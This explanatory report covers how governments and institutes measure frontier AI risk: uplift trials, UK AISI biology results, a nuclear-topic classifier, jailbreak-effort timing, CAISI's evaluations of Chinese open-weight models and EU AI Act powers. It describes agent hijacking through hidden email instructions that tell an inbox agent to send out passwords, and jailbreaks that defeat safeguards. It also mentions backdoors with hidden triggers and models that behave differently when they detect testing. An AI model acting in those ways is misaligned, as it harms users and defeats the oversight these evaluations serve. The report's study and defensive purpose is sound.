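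The trial's estimated uplift of 12 points was not statistically significant, but it fits a true uplift of 24 points as well as it fits none, because both are 12 points away. Even if the model made no difference, about one such trial in five would show a gap of six or more successes in either direction. A newspaper could truthfully report only the lack of statistical significance, and many readers would conclude that the model was harmless. NIST has objected that some people present benchmark results without error bars, and it lists how to identify and quantify uncertainty among the open problems of AI measurement.

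Adding participants would narrow the interval only slowly. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 3.5 to 20.5 points. The institute would need laboratory space and supervision for 400 novices to halve its margin of error, and the developer might have replaced the model by the time they finished.

The same result can also sound larger or smaller depending on the measure. The model raised the success rate by 12 percentage points, which is a 60 per cent increase in successes. Statisticians often prefer odds, which are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The odds were 16 to 34 with the model and 10 to 40 without it, so the odds ratio is 1.9. Its interval runs from about 0.8 to 4.7, which includes 1, the value that would mean no difference.

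The size of a trial matters even more when a rule depends on the result. Suppose the threshold for extra precautions is an uplift of 10 points. If officials act only when the whole interval lies above 10, this trial triggers nothing, and developers have a reason to keep their trials small. If they act unless the whole interval lies below 10, the trial triggers precautions, and developers have a reason to pay for larger ones. A threshold therefore needs a rule about who bears the burden of proof.

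Medical researchers have run randomised trials for decades, but an AI model is harder to study this way than a drug. A company may update its model halfway through a trial, whereas a drug stays the same. People in the comparison group may secretly use a chatbot at home, which would make the uplift look smaller. Novices who have never used a model for technical work may get less out of it than an attacker who has practised for months. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines the methodological problems with such trials and possible solutions.

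### What the UK institute found in 2025

UK AISI has published results from several of these stages, from written questions to laboratory work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers leading models released between 2022 and October 2025. The *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (December 2025) describes the report as the institute's first public overview of two years of testing. The table gives the main results in biology. The approximate scores in its last column come from applying the reported percentages to the experts' scores.

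| Test | Comparison | Result for the best models |
|---|---|---|
| More than 280 open-ended biology questions | Experts with PhDs or similar experience: 38% | Up to 60% above the experts, or about 61% |
| Questions about failed experiments | Experts: 44% | Almost 90% above the experts, or about 83% |
| Three tasks with photographs from the laboratory | Experts: 42%, 48% and 64% | Above the experts for the first time in mid-2025 |
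| Non-experts writing a laboratory protocol with AI | Non-experts with the internet only | Odds of a feasible protocol 4.7 times as high (interval 2.8 to 7.9) |

The first three rows measure the performance of models, and the last measures that of people. The written questions covered topics such as designing experiments and interpreting the output of scientific software. The institute wrote a similar set of more than 280 questions for chemistry, on which the experts scored 48 per cent. It normally gave a model each task ten times, or 20 times if the task included photographs. Other AI models graded the answers about failed experiments, and the institute said it was still working on how to check such graders.

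A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. The institute had AI judges score models' protocols from 1 to 10. A score below 5 meant that the protocol lacked at least one essential component. The institute then had a selection of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the scores. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024.

In the uplift study, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from genetic material. The lower end of the odds ratio's interval, 2.8, is far above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain their improvement with AI. The size of the improvement depends on how many people succeeded without AI, a number UK AISI does not give alongside the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 4.7 could mean that the share of people writing a feasible protocol rose from 20 per cent in the internet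 group to 54 per cent with AI, or from 2 per cent to about 9 per cent.

The report doesn't give the sizes of the two groups alongside the result either, but the width of the interval gives a rough idea. A simple comparison of two groups would need at least about 260 attempts in total to produce an interval that narrow, more than twice as many as in the invented trial.

Evidence from real laboratory work is weaker. UK AISI reported that in its internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But more determined people probably also use the model more, so the correlation doesn't prove that the model caused their success. The models could find DNA sequences in online databases, but they struggled to design a complete plasmid, a circular piece of DNA that genetic engineers use.

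Active Site ran its own laboratory trial in 2025, in which language models did not clearly improve novices' performance. Many biologists would have expected this, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. In one example, a model from mid-2025 recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model got both right.

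This affects what officials can infer from the trial about newer models. The result might hold for years if tacit knowledge was the only obstacle, because improvements in written advice would hardly matter. But if bad advice was part of the problem, the result may already be out of date, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that the advice had become more accurate by 2026. Novices may still be unable to follow accurate advice, and only a new trial with current models could settle whether they can.

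Since laboratory trials are slow, institutes also need tests they can repeat for every new model. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of test questions meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the American centre. A benchmark like this can show within days that a new model answers more chemistry questions correctly than the last one. Because it doesn't test whether a person could use those answers, a jump in the score is best treated as a reason to run a trial.

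### How nuclear secrets became a filter

With nuclear weapons, the people who knew which questions were dangerous weren't allowed to explain why. In the United States, much of that knowledge belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to protect the privacy of its users' conversations with Claude. In 2025 the two built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and concerning ones, without either side sharing the information it had to protect.

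The NNSA first spent a year red-teaming the model. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the agency used this work to list signs that a conversation might be about developing a nuclear weapon. Anthropic then used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of artificial ones, so it could test the classifier without real users' messages. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that there were more than 300 of these prompts and described how the agency checked the classifier's judgments.

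In this preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged no harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. If it sorted every prompt into one of two classes, these figures imply that about 27 per cent of the prompts, or about 80 out of 300, were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4 per cent of harmless prompts in the long run would still make no mistakes on a sample of 80 about one time in 20.

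Even a small false-alarm rate matters because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations about nuclear science concern weapons, and a classifier catches about 95 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Reviewers would see about 10,000 harmless conversations, or roughly 100 false alarms for every real case. Anthropic pointed out that an overcautious system might refuse to help students with legitimate nuclear engineering coursework, while a permissive one might help somebody dangerous.

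Anthropic deployed the classifier on real Claude conversations as part of its wider system for detecting misuse. It said early data suggested the classifier worked well there too, and it planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Although the NNSA had judged which labels were right, Anthropic decided whether to use the classifier.

The classifier's detection rate measures how often a filter recognises a dangerous subject. Unlike the uplift in a trial, it would be just as high for a model that knew nothing useful about weapons. The prompts were also artificial, and people who want to avoid detection will word their questions more carefully.

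### Measuring how well safeguards hold

UK AISI tests safeguards by looking for universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of forbidden requests. It has found at least one in every system it has tested. The jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

Because attackers always succeeded in the end, the institute measured how much effort they needed. It timed expert attackers as they searched for a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in two models released six months apart. They broke the older model in ten minutes using a weakness that was already public. The newer one took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

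Seven hours of expert work wouldn't deter a well-organised group, although UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The bigger problem is that a jailbreak only has to be found once. Whoever finds it can post it online, and protection then depends on how quickly the developer notices and fixes it. The time to the first jailbreak is therefore useful for comparing two systems, but it doesn't show how long either will stay secure.

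The progress was also uneven. Biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects, and the testers often found it much easier to get answers about other kinds of harm. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, since differences in ability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness. The effort a company had put into its defences mattered more. With open-weight models, users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any extra filters, and the developer can't repair copies already downloaded.

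The results of uplift trials and of attacks on safeguards need to be read together. Testers usually measure a model's abilities with the safeguards off, so a developer may accept that its model gives large uplift and argue that the safeguards make it fit for release. That argument depends on how well the safeguards have been tested. But a successful jailbreak doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. UK AISI warns that the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

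A third group of 50 novices in the invented trial could connect the two measurements by using the model as the company sells it, with all its safeguards on. If about ten of them succeeded, as in the group without AI, the safeguards would appear to remove most of the benefit, though with 50 people the margin of error would again be wide. The institute could also give some of the novices a jailbreak that experts had already found, since a real attacker might get one from the internet.

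UK AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. Building a model with a given ability gets cheaper every year, so eventually someone will offer that ability without safeguards. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can still delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Governments could use the delay to prepare.

### From the harmless task to real harm

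All these numbers describe harmless tasks or written answers, but governments want to know about weapons. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, biosecurity researcher Batalis (2026) suggests two questions for judging any such result: what did the researchers actually measure, and which claims does that support? The British study of protocols measured whether non-experts could write feasible instructions, so it supports the claim that AI helps people plan laboratory work. On its own, it doesn't support the claim that those people could carry out the work, let alone make a weapon.

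A trial can exaggerate the danger because its participants usually get a working laboratory and supplies, don't have to hide from the police, and have supervisors to keep them safe. A real attacker has to solve these problems, and a language model may be of little use with some of them. A trial can also understate the danger, because paid volunteers have less time and motivation than someone who has planned an attack for a year.

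How much a model's help matters also depends on how the stages of a project depend on one another. If a novice has a 50 per cent chance of completing each of four stages, his chance of completing all four is about 6 per cent. If a model raises his chance at one stage to 80 per cent, his overall chance rises to 10 per cent, which is a large relative increase but a small absolute one. If another stage is practically impossible for him, the help makes almost no difference. If the model raises his chance to 80 per cent at all four stages, his overall chance rises to 41 per cent. Evaluators can't distinguish these cases from a trial of a single stage, so they have to rely on the threat model to interpret the result.

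Outsiders can hardly check that interpretation. To judge whether a harmless task resembles the hard part of making a weapon, they would need to know what the hard part is, and governments have good reasons to keep that secret. Outsiders could still demand the sample sizes, success rates and error margins, which would be of little use to an attacker. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, which makes the results more uncertain.

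### Who chooses the threshold

Even a perfect trial wouldn't show how much uplift is too much. That depends on how many people might attempt an attack, how much harm they could do, and what scientists and students would lose if the model were less helpful or never released. An uplift of 12 points might be acceptable for a skill that any patient amateur can learn, but unacceptable for the last step an attacker needs to start an epidemic.

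For biological and chemical risks, developers have mostly set the thresholds themselves. UK AISI says it assesses models' abilities against the companies' own risk thresholds. The American government's classified threshold applies to cyber abilities instead.

Leaving the choice of threshold to the companies has practical advantages. They know their models best and can revise a threshold faster than a legislature can. With intervals as wide as the one in the invented trial, a limit written into law might give a false impression of precision. The companies also see the drawbacks of an overcautious limit, because their customers complain when a model refuses ordinary scientific questions.

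Most of the people an epidemic would kill are not the developer's customers, and they have no say in how much risk it accepts. Competition makes this worse, since a developer with a strict threshold may lose business to competitors with looser ones. These are the usual reasons for a public authority to set limits on dangerous products, and they apply here even though the measurements are imprecise. Without choosing a threshold of its own, a government could begin by requiring developers to publish theirs before testing and to state which end of the confidence interval they will act on. This would at least stop developers from changing their thresholds after seeing the results.

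## The US institute's tests of Chinese models

A duty to publish thresholds would bind only companies that a government can regulate. The American government has little power over DeepSeek and Z.ai, two Chinese AI developers, but it can test their models without asking because both companies publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

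The American institute, then called CAISI, published evaluations of three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026. When it announced the first evaluation, CAISI said President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to study leading Chinese models and publish the results. Its tasks included assessing what American and "adversary" systems can do, how widely people use foreign AI, the state of international competition, security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence". NIST also lists backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour among the possible dangers.

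### Testing without the developer's consent

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. The developers could not refuse, cut the testing short or choose which version the testers saw. In the 2024 test of OpenAI's o1, by contrast, the institutes had to work with a version that differed from the public one.

Without the developers' help, though, the testers had to rule out mistakes in their own setup. They used the settings that DeepSeek and Z.ai recommended, then checked that they could reproduce some of the companies' published scores. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower when the testers left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

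Once a model's weights are public, a test also comes too late to change the product. CAISI finished evaluating GLM-5.2 three weeks after its release, when anyone could already have downloaded it. Testing before the weights are out is harder. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish the weights up to 11 days later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is based on only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. The institutes had to estimate the model's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which widened the margin of error.

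The results apply to the weights but not necessarily to the companies' own apps. CAISI did not test either company's online service in its work on GLM-5.2, and it warned that those services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

### What the three evaluations found

| | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Z.ai GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 September 2025 | 1 May 2026 | 17 July 2026 |
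| Main comparison models | OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss; Anthropic's Opus 4 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini; Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5; Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview; DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Benchmarks | 19, including 13 of performance | 9 of performance | 9 of performance, plus tests of security and safeguards |
| Capability | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark | About 8 months behind | Similar to GPT-5.2, released 6 months earlier |
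| Cost | GPT-5 mini 35% cheaper on average | V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks | No comparison |
| Security and safeguards | Much weaker than American models | No test | Mixed |
| Foreign influence | Four times as many misleading state narratives as American models | No test | No test |

In 2025 the gap between the US and Chinese models was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI repeated some of the scores in its December evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40. They were almost level on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, where GPT-5 scored 89.8 and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89.

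To express a lag in months, CAISI (2026) adapted item response theory, a method developed for human examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. It then converts ability into points, with every 400 extra points multiplying the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro received 800 points and GPT-5.5 received 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high, so it should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

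DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only about two months, compared with CAISI's estimate of eight. The estimates differ mainly because they use different benchmarks. On CAISI's five science and mathematics benchmarks, V4 Pro scored within about six percentage points of GPT-5.5. It trailed by much more on three others: difficult hacking challenges (32 per cent against 71), abstract puzzles (46 against 79) and PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language (44 against 78). PortBench and the puzzles were not public, which is a good reason to give them weight, because it made it harder for any developer to train on them. But the hacking score is partly an estimate, since CAISI ran only some of the challenges and inferred the rest, and the puzzles alone made up one of the five equally weighted domains. The eight-month estimate therefore depends on these choices as well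 as on the model's performance.

CAISI's two DeepSeek evaluations produced different results on cost. In 2025 the American model GPT-5 mini cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's for similar performance, as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported. In 2026 CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, and V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive, depending on the benchmark. CAISI compared the total cost of solving a task, because a model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it writes at length. It counted only tasks that both models solved, so the figures leave out money spent on failed attempts.

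GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, according to CAISI. Its cyber abilities resembled those of Opus 4.6, then four months old. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in Chrome into a working attack, it scored 21 per cent, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5 and 57 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

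### How the mandate became a set of tests

To measure "security vulnerabilities", CAISI had to choose behaviour it could count, and it chose agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. For example, a stranger can email someone whose agent manages their inbox and include an instruction to send out the user's passwords. Testers can plant such instructions themselves and count how often the agent follows them.

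In the US institute's 2025 tests, agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Like the odds ratio in the British study of laboratory protocols, this ratio alone doesn't show how often the agents obeyed.

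GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI put it in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and tried 31 publicly known attacks. For each combination of malicious task and hiding place, the testers picked the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers then used an automated system that continually generates new attacks. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of them than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones, although this test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place.

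An agent that resists every known attack can still be vulnerable to new ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, so an attacker may be able to develop a method on one product and use it on another.

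To test safeguards, CAISI measured how often a model complied with harmful requests. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when they ran it as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build attacks. This was probably because the 30 requests stated a criminal purpose and the ExploitBench tasks did not. Security researchers also build such attacks, to prove that a flaw is real. The refusal rate on the 30 requests is therefore a poor guide to how much help a criminal who hid their purpose could get.

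In the biology test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI scored compliance and detail but did not check accuracy, so a long, wrong answer would have counted as a failure of the safeguards. However, CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place, and a user with the weights can remove them. It therefore presented its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

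"Malign foreign influence" was the hardest concern to quantify. CAISI asked the models politically sensitive questions and checked their answers against a list of narratives promoted by the Chinese Communist Party. The 2025 test had 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as the American reference models.

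In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Testing only in English would have missed most of the problem. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions by then, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

This test measures what a model writes, but influence also depends on whether readers believe it. The score doesn't show intent either, because a company may train its model to repeat official positions because Chinese censors require it, with no plan to persuade foreigners. Deciding which narratives belong on the list and which answers are misleading is also a more political judgement than deciding whether an agent sent out a password.

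### Concerns without a test

CAISI has published no comparable rate for backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that its maker can trigger, such as writing flawed code only for users who mention a particular government agency. Ordinary benchmarks would miss it unless a question contained the trigger, and no number of clean runs could prove that it wasn't there. Open weights help because researchers can run the model as often as they like and examine its internal workings, but they still have to know what to look for.

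The hijacking results are not evidence of a backdoor, which would require someone to have deliberately tampered with the model. A hijacked agent follows instructions from an outsider who has exploited a general weakness, and the contest showed that American models have this weakness too. DeepSeek spending less effort on security could explain the 12-fold difference.

Testing a downloaded model on CAISI's own servers also cannot show where a Chinese company stores conversations from its app or who can read them, which may matter more to many users than any benchmark score.

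CAISI found simple measures for the economic parts of its mandate. It tracked adoption through downloads, which rose by nearly 1,000 per cent for DeepSeek's models between January and September 2025. Download counts exclude people who use a model through an app and include people who try a model once and delete it.

### Choosing the comparison models

The finding that DeepSeek trailed the American frontier in 2025 is well supported. GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight benchmarks whose scores CAISI repeated in December. But GPT-5 is a closed model, so a hospital or bank that wants to keep its data on its own machines can't download it. For such a buyer, the relevant American model in the evaluation was gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released with open weights. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks and lost on the two cybersecurity ones. Both comparisons are fair, but it would be wrong to tell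 this buyer that American AI is ahead.

CAISI's stated rule for its 2026 cost comparison excluded American models that performed significantly worse than DeepSeek's V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per word, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This put DeepSeek at a disadvantage because the rule selected the American model best placed to compete on price, but V4 Pro was still cheaper on most benchmarks.

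Safeguards are harder to compare fairly. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI tested the American models' safeguards as the public encounters them, including any extra filters the companies run. GLM-5.2 had only its trained refusals, as it would if someone downloaded it and added no safeguards. This is the right comparison for judging what each company has made available to criminals, but it is less useful to a business that would add its own filters to GLM-5.2.

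For the ability tests, CAISI used versions of the closed American models that ordinary customers can't buy, with those extra filters switched off. The practical gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models on sale may be smaller than the gap in scores, especially on cyber tasks, because the filters may block those tasks.

### Whether CAISI is a neutral judge

CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, and its tasks include helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. It also depends on the goodwill of the American developers whose models it compares with Chinese ones. A Chinese developer could reasonably object that CAISI is working on behalf of its American competitors.

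The announcement of the 2025 evaluation supports the objection. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The results showed something narrower, because the evaluation covered only Chinese and American models, and an agent that strangers can easily hijack is dangerous wherever its developer is based. By publishing Lutnick's conclusion alongside the measurements, CAISI made it easy to mistake his conclusion for a finding of the evaluation.

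The 2026 publications kept testing and politics apart. The V4 Pro evaluation contains no statement from a cabinet member and no advice on whether to use the model. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop any on which DeepSeek did well. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, it marked uncertain judgements with "probably", printed Z.ai's claims beside its own results and acknowledged the model's resistance to hijacking. An institute that wanted only to make Chinese AI look bad would hardly have published that finding, or the one on V4 Pro's low cost.

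CAISI's defenders can also reply that others can check its work. The models' weights are public, and so are many of the benchmarks, including ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. DeepSeek or Z.ai could rerun those tests and expose a false score. UK AISI independently found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, which matches the American result. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent on ExploitBench and the joint British and American assessment two weeks later scored it at 24 per cent, but this difference is too small to change any of the conclusions.

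Several organisations tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September 2026, and Anthropic, which sells competing models, published its own 12 days later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which in 2024 had planned to rely on other bodies' research, followed on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). None of these organisations needed Z.ai's permission, and readers who distrust one assessment can consult another.

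Still, outsiders can't repeat some of the tests, because PortBench, the hijacking test and the sets of harmful requests are private. Readers therefore have to trust CAISI on some of the most contested results. An independent laboratory could ease this problem by running the private tests and agreeing to keep them confidential.

Repeating an evaluation also can't correct a bias in what it tests. Someone could reproduce every score in the 2025 evaluation and still object that CAISI tested for Chinese state narratives but not for American ones. The individual measurements therefore deserve more trust than the announcement's verdict that DeepSeek "lags behind".

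### Effects on procurement and bans

The evaluations had no legal effect of their own, and CAISI announced no purchasing rule with any of the three.

CAISI's findings can still influence buyers. In June 2026, after reports that the government had ordered CAISI to stop publishing evaluations, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let publication continue where possible. Budd argued that the research on DeepSeek's security flaws helped developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. On this view, the evaluations help buyers only if they are published.

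CAISI's closest formal link to procurement is an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. NIST says the agreement supports the evaluation of AI at the procurement stage for USAi, a federal AI platform. NIST's summary doesn't mention DeepSeek or Z.ai. Before an agency could exclude a model because agents based on it are easy to hijack, it would have to specify the test and set a maximum hijacking rate. If the rule applied to every supplier, some American models might fail it too.

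A purchasing ban could protect federal agencies from hijacked agents and slanted answers, but it would not stop a criminal who had already downloaded the weights. The developer decides when to release them. In August 2026, Z.ai chose to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

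## The EU AI Office: checking models against the law

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models, test the models and demand their withdrawal from the EU market. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work. The AI Act treats the two names as interchangeable, but in practice the Office's staff investigate and the Commission takes the binding decisions.

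The Office also resembles a safety institute, and *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) lists its A3 unit among the bodies that may play a similar role. The Office can therefore both test a model and help decide whether the developer has met its legal duties, while the British and American institutes can only test.

### What the AI Act requires of developers

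The duties fall on "providers", the companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU. According to the European Commission's text of Article 53, each provider must document how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. It must give this documentation to the Office on request. It must also tell companies that build on the model what the model can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

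Developers who release a model openly, including its weights, don't have to prepare the documentation for the Office or for other companies. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk specific to the most capable models, with large effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Z.ai and DeepSeek would therefore have to prepare the documentation for such a model even if they published its weights.

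Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. There is also a shortcut. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic, to train it. Engineers usually estimate this number, C, from the number of parameters in the model, N, and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, D:

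C ≈ 6 × N × D

Suppose Heron, the invented model that helped people break into a copy of a hospital network, has 400 billion parameters and its developer, Northgate, trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold. Northgate can calculate this before training begins, and it must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing a model above the threshold.

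Compute is easy to count but is a crude proxy for danger. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, yet better data or training methods might make the model as useful to a hacker as one above the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. It can also amend the threshold through a delegated act, a secondary rule that doesn't require reopening the whole law.

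Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four further duties. They must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks. Because evaluation is itself a legal duty, a developer that never tests such a model breaks the law even if the model is harmless.

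### From a request for documents to a recall

| Article | What the Commission may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | It must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with its own staff or independent experts | The information it has is insufficient to judge compliance, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request compliance, measures to reduce risk, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
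| 101 | Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to respond |

These powers are stronger than the word "request" suggests, because Article 101 allows fines for refusing to provide information, give access to a model or comply with a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

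To check ordinary compliance, the Commission has to request information under Article 91 before it can evaluate the model. If it suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model without that request, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but oddly the text sets no such condition for a recall. A court would presumably still expect strong evidence for a recall, since it is the harsher step.

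The European Commission can demand far more access than the British and American testers had in 2024, when they had to judge o1 from a version unlike the public one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, lists model weights, source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Access may extend to everything the provider's own employees can see. The Commission can also make a provider switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

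The same regulation lets the Commission block a model's release, a power the Ada Lovelace Institute has wanted for Britain. In urgent cases, when there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight suggests an infringement. If the model has open weights, though, a ban or recall works only if it comes before people have downloaded the model.

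Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the infringement to impose a fine, and each step in an investigation restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A revision of the Act just before these powers took effect left them unchanged. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the revision, Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate part of the law. The Commission's consolidated text of that date shows no changes to Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101. However, the revision expanded the Office's work on finished AI products. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus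 on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Office now also supervises AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions, and has new investigatory powers.

### One developer under the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risk but doesn't specify how, or how far. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides much of the detail. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Developers can follow the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a formal technical standard, or they can convince the European Commission that another method is adequate, as the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the Code.

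If Northgate signs the Code, it first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing policy for managing the risks of its models, and gives the Office a copy. Under the Code, every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Northgate must also look for other systemic risks from its model and write scenarios of how each might lead to harm.

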